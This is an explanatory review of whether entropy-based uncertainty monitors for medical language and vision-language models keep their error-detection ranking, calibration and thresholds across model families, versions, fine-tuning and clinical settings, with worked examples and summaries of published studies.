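# Do entropy-based uncertainty monitors for medical AI transfer between models and clinical settings?

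## What does an entropy monitor measure, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

An entropy monitor is a rule that flags or withholds an AI model's answer when the model's output is too uncertain. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when all the probability sits on one outcome and grows as the probability spreads over several. In a hospital, the monitor screens the answers a clinician gets from a language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and text and answers in text. Low-entropy answers go through, and the others go to a person. The developer will have tested the monitor on one model and one collection of cases, but the hospital will probably run a different model, or a later version, on its own patients. The monitor transfers if it still works there, which can mean more than one thing.

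Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor of this kind in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*. The system asks GPT-4o the same question about a medical image fifteen times at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which lets the answers vary. GPT-4o then groups the answers by meaning, the software computes the entropy over the group sizes, and the system answers only if the entropy is at or below a cut-off such as 0.3. For one image, the answers varied enough to give an entropy of 0.5, so the cut-off would have blocked a correct answer. For another, all fifteen answers wrongly identified the image as a non-contrast MRI, so the entropy was 0 and the system would have given the wrong answer.

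In that study, a blocked question gets no answer. Other designs send it for further review. For example, *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that sends high-entropy cases to a supervising software component before the user sees them.

### Predictive, token and semantic entropy

When a model chooses from a fixed list, such as the options of a multiple-choice question, one forward pass yields a probability for every option. Predictive entropy summarises them:

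PE(x) = −Σ P(y | x) ln P(y | x), summed over the possible answers y to the question x.

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Four equally likely options give an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, while a model that puts 0.97 on one option and 0.01 on each of the other three has an entropy of 0.17 nats. Entropy measures the spread of the model's own probabilities, regardless of which answer is correct, so it detects errors only to the extent that models err more often when that spread is wide.

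Free text offers no fixed list. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Token entropy is the entropy of that distribution at step t:

Hₜ = −Σ p(v | x, earlier tokens) ln p(v | x, earlier tokens), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

To score a whole answer, developers usually average Hₜ over its tokens. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) also describes a variant that gives important tokens more weight. Both scores mix uncertainty about content with uncertainty about wording. If a model splits its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", token entropy is high even though both terms name the same diagnosis.

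Studies use the names of entropy measures inconsistently. *Word-Sequence Entropy* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024), a study of open-ended medical questions, uses "token-wise entropy" for −log p of the one token the model picked, and "predictive entropy" for the sum of those values averaged over several sampled answers. If the picked token had probability 0.7 and a single rival had 0.3, the token-wise entropy by this definition is 0.36 nats, while the entropy of the distribution is 0.61 nats. The base of the logarithm also varies. Wienholt and colleagues use base 10 and other studies use base 2, so 0.5 nats can appear as 0.22 in base 10 or 0.72 bits in base 2. Others therefore can't apply a published threshold without knowing its formula and base.

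Semantic entropy removes the wording problem by computing the entropy over meanings:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), summed over groups c of answers that mean the same.

P(c | x) is the sum of the model's probabilities for the sampled answers in group c, rescaled so that the totals across groups sum to one. Where the model's probabilities are hidden, a discrete version uses the share of samples in each group. Kuhn and colleagues proposed the grouping idea earlier, but *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) brought it into wide use.

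### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a clinician asks for the most likely diagnosis in a 58-year-old man with sudden tearing chest pain that spreads to his back and blood pressure that differs between his arms. The software samples ten answers, groups them by meaning, and computes the discrete version of the score. All ten answers are invented for this example.

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share p | −p ln p |
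|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection | "Aortic dissection"; "An aortic dissection"; "A dissection of the aorta"; "Most likely a dissecting aorta"; "This is aortic dissection"; "Type A aortic dissection" | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Heart attack | "Myocardial infarction"; "A heart attack"; "An MI" | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Pulmonary embolism | "Pulmonary embolism" | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. If the software had counted the ten wordings as ten different answers, the entropy would have been ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

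Grouping the answers requires judgement. Farquhar and colleagues group two answers together if each implies the other, and use a second language model to decide whether they do. "Type A aortic dissection" implies "aortic dissection", but not the reverse, so a strict check would put the more specific answer in its own group. The shares become 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy rises to 1.17. A threshold of 1 nat would now flag the question, although the model's ten answers have not changed. Farquhar and colleagues report such a case, in which their software separated answers that gave a full date from one that gave only the year, and scored the model as uncertain. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, sets a looser rule designed for clinical text that groups answers if they name the same diagnosis, the same drug or drug class, or the same management plan, whatever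 their level of detail.

The grouping rule and the model that applies it are therefore both part of the monitor. In the radiology system, GPT-4o groups its own answers, so a hospital that replaced GPT-4o would change both the model being monitored and part of the monitor.

### The errors that semantic entropy targets

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models: LLaMA 2 Chat in three sizes, Falcon Instruct in two, and Mistral Instruct. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), real search queries (NQ-Open), school mathematics (SVAMP) and life sciences (BioASQ). BioASQ is the closest to medicine, but none of the five contains patient data. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and generated a separate low-temperature answer, which GPT-4 judged for correctness against the reference answer.

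The measure of success was AUROC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Averaged over the 30 pairings of model and dataset, semantic entropy scored 0.790, while entropy without the grouping step scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698, and a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states scored 0.687.

The paper's target is what it calls confabulation, an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random seed would have produced a different one. In its medical example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly names the KRAS mutation G12C and sometimes names G12D. Sampling exposes this kind of error because the answers vary. It does not expose an error that the model repeats every time because it learned a misconception or reasons wrongly in a systematic way. If all ten answers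 about the man with chest pain had been "myocardial infarction", the entropy would have been zero even if that diagnosis was wrong.

Ma and colleagues report that in some general-knowledge datasets, the model was wrong on nearly half of the questions where every sample agreed. Across all the unanimous questions, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because it gives each one the same score. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, but that dataset is built around common human misconceptions, so it is close to a worst case by design and reveals little about the usual rate of unanimous errors. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) provides a health example. Under one way of prompting, Llama 3.3 70B labelled 98.8% of the safe cases as unsafe, and its accuracy was 50.6% even though the mean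 entropy of its verdicts was only 0.047 bits. Other models in the same test had zero entropy and perfect accuracy, so an observer could hardly have distinguished them from Llama by entropy alone.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors made up a large part of all errors in the models they tested. Their evidence is that semantic entropy outperformed methods that could in principle catch other kinds of error as well. The argument seems sound for those models and questions. But the share of errors that are arbitrary limits how many the monitor can catch, and that share depends on the model and on what people ask it.

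### How to score a monitor

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, write it as a probability:

AUROC = P(score of a correct answer < score of a wrong answer), for one correct and one wrong answer drawn at random.

For example, a model might give three correct answers with entropies of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with entropies of 0.5 and 0.9. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Multiplying all the entropies by ten would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

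The AUROC does depend on who decides which answers are correct. Santilli and colleagues graded the same general-domain answers with seven automatic methods and found that the ranking of the uncertainty scores changed with the grader. Answer length was one cause. Some uncertainty scores rise with length, and some word-overlap graders mark long answers down, so the two agree because of length rather than correctness. Random grading mistakes only pull the AUROC towards 0.5, whereas mistakes that correlate with the uncertainty score can push it either way. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that testers can raise a favoured method's ranking by choosing the grader. If radiologists grade the answers at one hospital and a word-overlap formula is used at another, a gap between the two AUROCs may come from the grading alone.

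Calibration asks whether stated confidence matches observed accuracy. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets about 80 of them right. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the n predictions into bins Bₘ by confidence and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

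ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |accuracy in Bₘ − mean confidence in Bₘ|.

*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out that the ECE has no sign, so an overconfident model and an underconfident one can have the same value. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that the binned ECE understates the true calibration error. An entropy of 0.6 nats is not an estimate of the chance of an error, so calibration has to refer either to the probability of the top answer or to a table, built from past cases, that converts entropy into an error rate.

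Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers instead of passing to a human. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) pairs it with selective risk, the error rate among the answered cases. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The radiology study reports three points on such a curve for GPT-4o on 706 questions. With no monitor, coverage is 100% and risk is 48.3%. A threshold of 0.6 lowers coverage to 70.7% and risk to 37.1%, and a threshold of 0.3 lowers them to 47.3% and 23.7%.

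### Ranking, calibration and threshold can part company

A monitor's ranking transfers if its AUROC is as good on the new model or at the new hospital. Its calibration transfers if a given score still corresponds to the same chance of error. Its threshold transfers if the same cut-off still gives similar coverage and a similar error rate among the released answers.

A small calculation shows how the three differ. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose model A answers two yes-or-no questions, and model B is a copy of A with every logit doubled. Doubling the logits squares the odds, so odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9.

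| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1: probability of the chosen answer | 0.700 | 0.845 |
| Question 1: entropy (nats) | 0.611 | 0.432 |
| Question 2: probability of the chosen answer | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| Question 2: entropy (nats) | 0.325 | 0.066 |
| Flagged at a threshold of 0.5 nats | Question 1 | none |

Both models choose the same answers and so have the same accuracy. Both give question 1 the higher entropy, and the same would hold for any number of yes-or-no questions, so the AUROC is identical. The calibration is not. If A is right on 70% of questions like the first and 90% of questions like the second, its ECE is 0, and B, which is right equally often but claims more, has an ECE of about 0.12 when the two kinds are equally common. The threshold fails outright. A cut-off of 0.5 nats catches question 1 in A and nothing in B, where the equivalent cut-off would be about 0.22.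 (Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, would turn B back into A.)

The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only for questions with two answers. For example, A might split its probability evenly between two options on one three-option question, leaving almost none for the third, and assign 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 on another. The entropies are 0.69 and 0.74 nats, so the second question ranks as more uncertain. After the logits are doubled, the entropies are 0.69 and 0.24, so the order reverses. Rescaling can therefore change the AUROC too.

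The threshold problem occurs in real models. Wienholt and colleagues ran the same 706 questions through GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two models from the same developer. With a cut-off of 0.3, 334 answers were released for GPT-4o and 499 for GPT-4.1. Of the released answers, 23.7% were wrong for GPT-4o. For GPT-4.1, the reported accuracy of 63.8% implies an error rate of 36.2%, although the paper's separate figures for its two datasets imply 31.7%. On either figure, a hospital that upgraded the model without changing the cut-off would have released many more answers, with a higher error rate among them. To release 499 answers with GPT-4o, the cut-off had to be raised to 0.6. Wienholt and colleagues advise resetting the threshold for each model.

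A score can also stay calibrated after a move that disrupts clinicians' workload. Suppose a second hospital sees harder cases, but an entropy of 0.5 still means a 20% chance of error there. Every released answer then stays within the same risk limit, but more cases exceed the threshold and go to clinicians.

### Why AUROC needs accuracy beside it

AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones, so it doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong. For example, a monitor could catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 30% of correct answers on two models, one with 95% accuracy and the other with 60%. In 1,000 questions to the first model, it would flag 40 errors and 285 correct answers, so only about one flag in eight would mark a real error. The 675 released answers would include 10 errors, or 1.5%. In 1,000 questions to the second, it would flag 320 errors and 180 correct answers, so nearly two flags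 in three would be justified, but the 500 released answers would include 80 errors, or 16%. Clinicians using the first model may come to ignore the flags, and those using the second may trust released answers that they should check.

Traub and colleagues give a formula that joins the two quantities. Their measure is the rate of undetected errors, averaged over all thresholds:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)², where acc is the model's accuracy.

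At an AUROC of 0.80, it is 0.011 for the model with 95% accuracy and 0.128 for the one with 60%, about twelve times as much. The opposite mistake is to judge a monitor by its risk-coverage curve alone. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) warns that a more accurate model can have a lower curve even if its scores are no better at identifying its failures, so it relies on measures such as AUROC. A test of transfer should report both AUROC and the risk-coverage curve.

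Prevalence also matters within a single test set. One of the two radiology datasets, VQA-Med 2019, has 125 questions on each of four topics, and GPT-4o got 81.6% right when asked for the imaging technique but only 13.6% when asked what was abnormal. With the 0.3 cut-off, its overall accuracy rose from 59.0% to 79.0%. Much of that rise came from a change in the mix of questions, because the filter removed nearly all those about abnormalities. If accuracy within each topic had not changed, the new mix alone would have raised overall accuracy to 72.6%, about two-thirds of the gain. A radiology department would mostly want to ask about abnormalities, but with the cut-off GPT-4o answered only 11 of those 125 questions and got four right.

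## Does entropy find errors equally well in different model families?

Entropy finds errors better in some models than in others, and on medical exam questions a model's accuracy explains more of the difference than its family does. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Three were from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o), and the other six were a smaller and a larger version each of Meta's Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma 2. The team repeated the test with exam questions from India (in English), mainland China and Taiwan (in Chinese) and France (in French). Each model answered with one letter, and the team recorded that letter's probability and the entropy over the possible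 letters (predictive entropy).

Entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82 in GPT-4 and 0.87 in GPT-4o. The probability of the chosen letter had the same AUROCs in both models, and the two measures nearly matched in almost all the others. When only two letters have any probability, the top probability determines the entropy, so both measures rank the questions identically. The rankings can differ when more letters have some probability. A top probability of 0.7 gives an entropy of 0.61 nats if one other letter has the remaining 0.3, and 0.94 nats if three letters share it equally. Apparently, too few exam questions produce that kind of spread to change the ranking much.

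Perplexity did worse in every model. It combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, which followed a fixed template and included a confidence rating. Only the letter answers the question, so the other tokens probably add noise. For Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the letter alone. The models' stated confidence did worse still, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.70.

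The next table uses letter probability because Bentegeac and colleagues report it for all nine models. The accuracies marked "about" are calculated from the hit rates and error rates they report at one cut-off per model.

| Model | Accuracy on the US exam | AUROC of letter probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | about 79% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | about 79% | 0.84 |
| Phi-3-Medium | about 67% | 0.76 |
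| Gemma 2 27B | about 64% | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 62% | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 60% | 0.74 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 57% | 0.71 |

GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B come from different developers but have about the same accuracy, and their AUROCs differ by 0.02. Among the three models with 60% to 62% accuracy, AUROC varies by 0.04, compared with 0.17 across the whole table. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC is above 0.95.

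Lucky guesses may explain part of this link. Suppose a model answers 20% of the questions on a four-option exam correctly with low entropy and guesses on the other 80% with high entropy. A quarter of the guesses are right, so half of its correct answers have the same high entropy as its wrong ones, and the AUROC is 0.75. If a model instead answers 80% correctly with low entropy and guesses on the rest, the AUROC is 0.97, even though entropy separates guesses from other answers equally well in both models. Real models have lower AUROCs than these because they also give wrong answers with low entropy.

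A change of language can weaken the signal in the same model. On the exam from mainland China, the AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Bentegeac and colleagues suspect that these small models were trained on little Chinese text.

### The near-chance results of 2024

Earlier results were much worse. *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering* (Wu, Yu and Zhou, 2024) tested Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion parameters on three sets of medical questions, sampling five answers per question. Averaged over both models and all three sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, as did an entropy computed from the token probabilities of the sampled answers without grouping them by meaning.

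On PubMedQA, which asks for a yes, no or maybe about a research abstract, the 7B model answered 65% of the questions correctly and semantic entropy scored 0.63. On MedQA, the source of the US exam questions in the later study, the model answered only 30% correctly and semantic entropy scored 0.52. Semantic entropy did no better with the 13B model, scoring 0.49 on MedQA. Wu and colleagues attributed entropy's weakness in medicine to errors that the model makes with high confidence.

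Llama 3.1 8B, a later model of the same family and almost the same size, reached about 62% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.73 on MedQA. The whole gain can't be credited to the newer model, because the method also changed. Wu and colleagues compared complete sampled answers, while Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of a single answer letter. Still, the 2024 figures no longer describe how well entropy can find errors on medical exams, and a model's family is a poor guide to that performance when accuracy doubles between generations.

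### Medical images: same accuracy, different signal

Accuracy explains less when the models have to read images. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026) tested twelve VLMs from five families on 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, such as CT scans, X-rays and photographs of skin. They sampled ten replies to each question, grouped them by the chosen option, and calculated semantic entropy over those choices. Semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.66. A simpler measure, the negative log-likelihood of the chosen letter, which rises as the letter's probability falls, scored between 0.49 and 0.72 and beat semantic entropy in ten of the twelve models.

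The questions were hard for all twelve models, whose accuracy ran from 34% to 47%. Accuracy correlates strongly with the AUROC of the letter score (0.78, calculated from the published figures). Models with the same accuracy can still differ in AUROC, as five of the twelve do.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, letter score | ECE, letter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 39.0% | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
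| MedGemma-27B | 39.3% | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.4% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OV-8B | 42.8% | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

LLaVA-v1.6-34B and MedGemma-27B are almost equally accurate, but the letter score ranks errors far better in LLaVA. A gap of 0.12 would rarely arise by chance with this many questions. MedGemma is a biomedical model and LLaVA is a general one, so the gap could come from the difference in training or in model family.

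The last three rows show that calibration can vary much more than ranking. The letter score has nearly the same AUROC in Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-OV-8B and GPT-4.1-Mini, but its calibration error is three times as high in GPT-4.1-Mini as in Qwen2-VL-7B. If a hospital switched between those two models, the score would still rank answers about as well, but a given value would no longer indicate the same chance of error. Fazla and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-Mini was poorly calibrated with all eight uncertainty scores they tried, so they suspect that the later stages of its training made its probabilities overconfident.

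Semantic entropy found errors better in the larger models of each family that had more than one size of the same release. The gain from the smallest model to the largest ranged from 0.01 in Molmo to 0.05 in Qwen2.5-VL and MedGemma. The letter score improved less consistently with size, and in MedGemma it fell from 0.58 to 0.55.

### Overconfidence on questions that punish habit

A model can do well on standard exams and still be consistently wrong on unusual cases. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes an anticoagulant, which usually suggests a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66% correct. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5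 Pro at 50%, and OpenAI's o1 at 48%.

The team asked each model every question fifteen times and calculated its confidence in two ways, from the entropy of the answers and from the share that agreed. They chose repeated sampling because earlier medical research had found it better than token probabilities, although token probabilities did better for most models in the later image benchmark. All four leading models were overconfident on both measures. Smaller models, including Mistral, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were more overconfident and less accurate.

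Kim and colleagues measured calibration with reliability plots and the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model that is right half the time scores 0.25 if its stated confidence is always 50%, and 0.50 if it is always 100%. These results don't show whether entropy still ranked the wrong answers above the right ones.

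The sampling method may also have exaggerated the overconfidence. The team set the temperature to zero where it could and created variation by changing the patient's age by up to ten days. Such a small change probably produces fewer different answers than ordinary sampling, which would lower the entropy.

Even so, repeated runs revealed some persistent errors. On eight of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 was right in at most 4 of 15 runs, and on nine others it was right in at least 11.

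### The best entropy score depends on the model

None of the medical studies compares many versions of token entropy across model families. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) does so outside medicine, testing nine open models from six families, with 3 to 20 billion parameters, on ten mathematics and science benchmarks. The models wrote out their reasoning and a free-form final answer, which a second language model checked against the reference answer.

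At each step of generation, the software computes the entropy over the 20 most likely next tokens, the most that commercial interfaces expose. It then reduces the series of entropies for each answer to 17 features. Ten describe the distribution of the entropies: the mean, the maximum, the standard deviation, five percentiles and two measures of shape. Another is their sum. The other six come from the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote. For example, the average negative log-likelihood is the mean of −log p over those tokens. Three of these six give the same ranking as each other, and another two also match each other, so the 17 features produce only 14 different rankings.

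The AUROCs below are for MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems.

| Model | Mean token entropy | Summed token entropy | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Ministral-3 3B | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
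| Gemma 3 12B | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

Average negative log-likelihood has an AUROC of 0.70 in Phi-3.5-mini and 0.41 in GPT-OSS-20B. The second figure is below chance, so a monitor built on this score would be more likely to flag GPT-OSS-20B's correct answers than its wrong ones. Developers can't fix this by reversing the score for this model, because on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it reaches 0.76 in the usual direction. Mean token entropy, a closely related score, works well in GPT-OSS-20B on all three benchmarks for which the paper gives AUROCs.

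How well these scores find errors can differ within a model family. Every score in the table works well in Qwen3 4B and poorly in Qwen3 8B. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two models are nearly level, with 0.82 and 0.80 for summed entropy.

Summed entropy is the safest choice in this table, but it grows with the length of the answer. Some of its success may come from models writing longer answers to questions that are hard for them, and clinical answers can be long for other reasons.

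The kind of question also matters. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), another general-domain paper, compares semantic entropy with an entropy that doesn't group answers by meaning in seven Qwen and Gemma models. The ungrouped entropy scored higher in all seven on one dataset (0.885 to 0.833 in Qwen2.5-7B), while semantic entropy scored higher in all seven on another (0.809 to 0.770 in the same model). The two families had similar scores on the first dataset. On the second, ungrouped entropy scored at least 0.74 in every Qwen model and below 0.70 in both Gemma models.

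In general-purpose VLMs, there is only a weak link between a model's accuracy and how well entropy finds its errors, unlike in the medical exams. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested twelve InternVL and Qwen-VL models on non-medical images and scored each answer by its highest token entropy. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the AUROC stayed between 0.63 and 0.71 and was no higher for larger models. Newer generations were more accurate, but the AUROC fell from 0.69 for Qwen2-VL-7B to 0.63 for Qwen3-VL-8B. These averages may hide an improvement on short answers, where this score works, because they also include long answers, where it is close to chance.

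Seifi and colleagues also found that the temperature setting can matter more than the model family. On short answers, the highest token entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 at a temperature of 0.1, and 0.75 in a second pass at a temperature of 1. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top token, which shrinks the differences in entropy that the monitor relies on, so a comparison between two families means little unless both ran at the same temperature.

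### A recipe that works after refitting

Since no single score was reliable everywhere, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained a classifier to combine several of them. For each answer x, the classifier estimates the probability P̂(x) that the answer is correct. The estimated accuracy on a group of answers D is the average:

Â(D) = (1 / |D|) Σ P̂(x), summed over the answers x in D.

In the better of two training settings, the classifier learned from an easy benchmark, GSM8K, and a hard one, OlympiadBench, and then estimated the model's accuracy on the eight other benchmarks. It used the ten features that describe the entropy distribution. The correlation between estimated and true accuracy ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across the nine models and was at least 0.90 in eight. The average error ranged from 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini to 15 for GPT-OSS-20B. The paper's text describes Qwen3-8B as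 the weakest model, but GPT-OSS-20B ranks lower in the paper's results for this setting.

Training the classifiers on two benchmarks of medium difficulty instead gave similar correlations but raised the errors to between 9 and 19 points. Correlations can stay high despite such errors because they don't change when every estimate is too high by the same amount. A monitor could therefore rank a hospital's services correctly while overstating the accuracy of all of them.

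A simpler method did at least as well as the classifier overall. It sets a cut-off on one score so that the share of labelled answers on the confident side equals their known accuracy, then uses the share of new answers on that side as its accuracy estimate. With the highest token entropy as the score, the median error across all the training sets and models was 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier.

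Memoli Buffa and Del Corro ran the whole procedure separately for each of nine models, so each classifier was trained and tested only on its own model's answers. The study is good evidence that the method works across model families when labelled answers from each new model are available, but it does not test whether a classifier trained on one model works on another. The reversed score in GPT-OSS-20B gives some reason to doubt that it would, because a classifier trained on Phi-3.5-mini to treat a high average negative log-likelihood as a sign of error would make the wrong adjustment there. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro advise retraining whenever the prompt style or decoding settings change.

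### Accurate averages from poor case-level scores

Estimates of group accuracy could be good even when the classifier barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Across all model and benchmark pairs, the AUROC for single answers explained 0.5% of the variation in group-level error in the better setting and 9.7% in the other.

For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of two clinics and gets 90 right in the first and 60 in the second. The monitor gives every answer in the first clinic a 0.9 probability of being correct, and every answer in the second a 0.6 probability. These probabilities equal the model's accuracy in each clinic. But within each clinic all the answers have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and clinicians can't use the monitor to choose which answers to check.

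Scores vary within a group, but their errors cancel in the average if scores are too high about as often as they are too low. This averaging doesn't help with a single case, so flagging individual cases depends on discrimination, while group estimates depend on calibration.

Pooling data from the two clinics can hide the problem. The AUROC rises to 0.70 in the combined dataset because wrong answers come more often from the clinic with the lower score. A developer could report that figure in good faith even though the monitor is useless for choosing cases within either clinic. Such a monitor could help a hospital identify a service where the model has begun to fail, but an entropy monitor that withholds individual answers needs a separate test.

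### Chat data split the families

The group-level method was less dependable on open-ended conversation. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used 1,300 turns from real user conversations in eleven categories, and GPT-5.4-Mini scored each response from 1 to 10. For each model, they trained the classifier on ten categories and used it to estimate the score of the eleventh.

The estimates correlated strongly with the judge's scores in four of the nine models: Phi-3.5-mini (0.91), Llama 3.1 8B (0.89), Gemma 3 12B (0.84) and Gemma 3 4B (0.79). In the other five, the correlations ranged from 0.54 for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B down to −0.22 for Ministral-3 3B, and none was clearly different from zero. The correlations are imprecise because there are only eleven categories. For the two models at 0.54, the 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.86, so a strong correlation remains possible.

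Model family seems to matter more here than it did on the exams. Both Gemma models are in the successful group, and both Qwen and both Ministral models are outside it. Three pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the paper does not explain what separates the groups. Success in mathematics did not predict success here either. Qwen3-4B had the best summed-entropy score on MATH, but its correlation on chat data was 0.22.

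The useful features also differed between models. In Phi-3.5-mini, summed entropy correlated at only 0.14 with the chat scores, while mean entropy correlated at 0.91. Response length alone did not explain the results, although it came fairly close in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.75. These figures all measure agreement with one AI judge's scores, which may differ from a clinician's.

### The frontier models of 2026

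None of these studies tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The only proprietary model in the 2026 medical image benchmark was GPT-4.1-Mini, and Seifi and colleagues tested only open models. *Entropy Sentinel* uses GPT-5.4-Mini to judge other models' answers but does not measure GPT-5.4-Mini's entropy.

Some entropy monitors need token probabilities, which developers do not always provide. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because their interfaces did not provide these probabilities at the time of the study. Without them, a hospital can use discrete semantic entropy, which requires extra queries.

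Reasoning models work through many steps before they answer, and Bentegeac and colleagues expect this to make uncertainty harder to estimate than it is from a single letter. A model that has reasoned its way to a wrong diagnosis may give the final letter a probability close to 1. The rise in AUROC from Phi-3-Mini to GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence that a more accurate reasoning model would have a still higher one.

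## How does fine-tuning change the entropy signal?

Fine-tuning can concentrate a model's output probabilities on fewer tokens or spread them out, depending on the training objective. A base model learns only to predict the next token in a large body of text. The developer then trains it on example questions and answers (instruction tuning), and usually on rewards or preferences between answers. A medical AI company or a hospital may add training on medical text. Each stage can change the entropy that a monitor measures, even though the model family stays the same.

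### Base models and instruction tuning

Developers train base models to minimise cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. A model can lower this loss by correcting its overconfidence. Suppose on some questions it puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, and that meaning is right 60% of the time. The average loss from dividing its probability between that meaning and the rest is 0.696 nats. Lowering the 70% to 60% would cut the loss to 0.673, the lowest possible value.

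Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use this idea to explain why a base model's confidence can match its accuracy although nobody trained it to. They group sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Here, each correction raises or lowers the probability of every wording of the top answer by an amount that depends only on this confidence. They prove that the confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction would reduce the loss.

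The rest of the theory is partly conjecture. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start the correction with its first token. It can do that only if it can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will divide among meanings, though it doesn't have to predict which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that training finds any correction that is this easy to learn, and they support the assumption with experiments and proofs of weaker claims.

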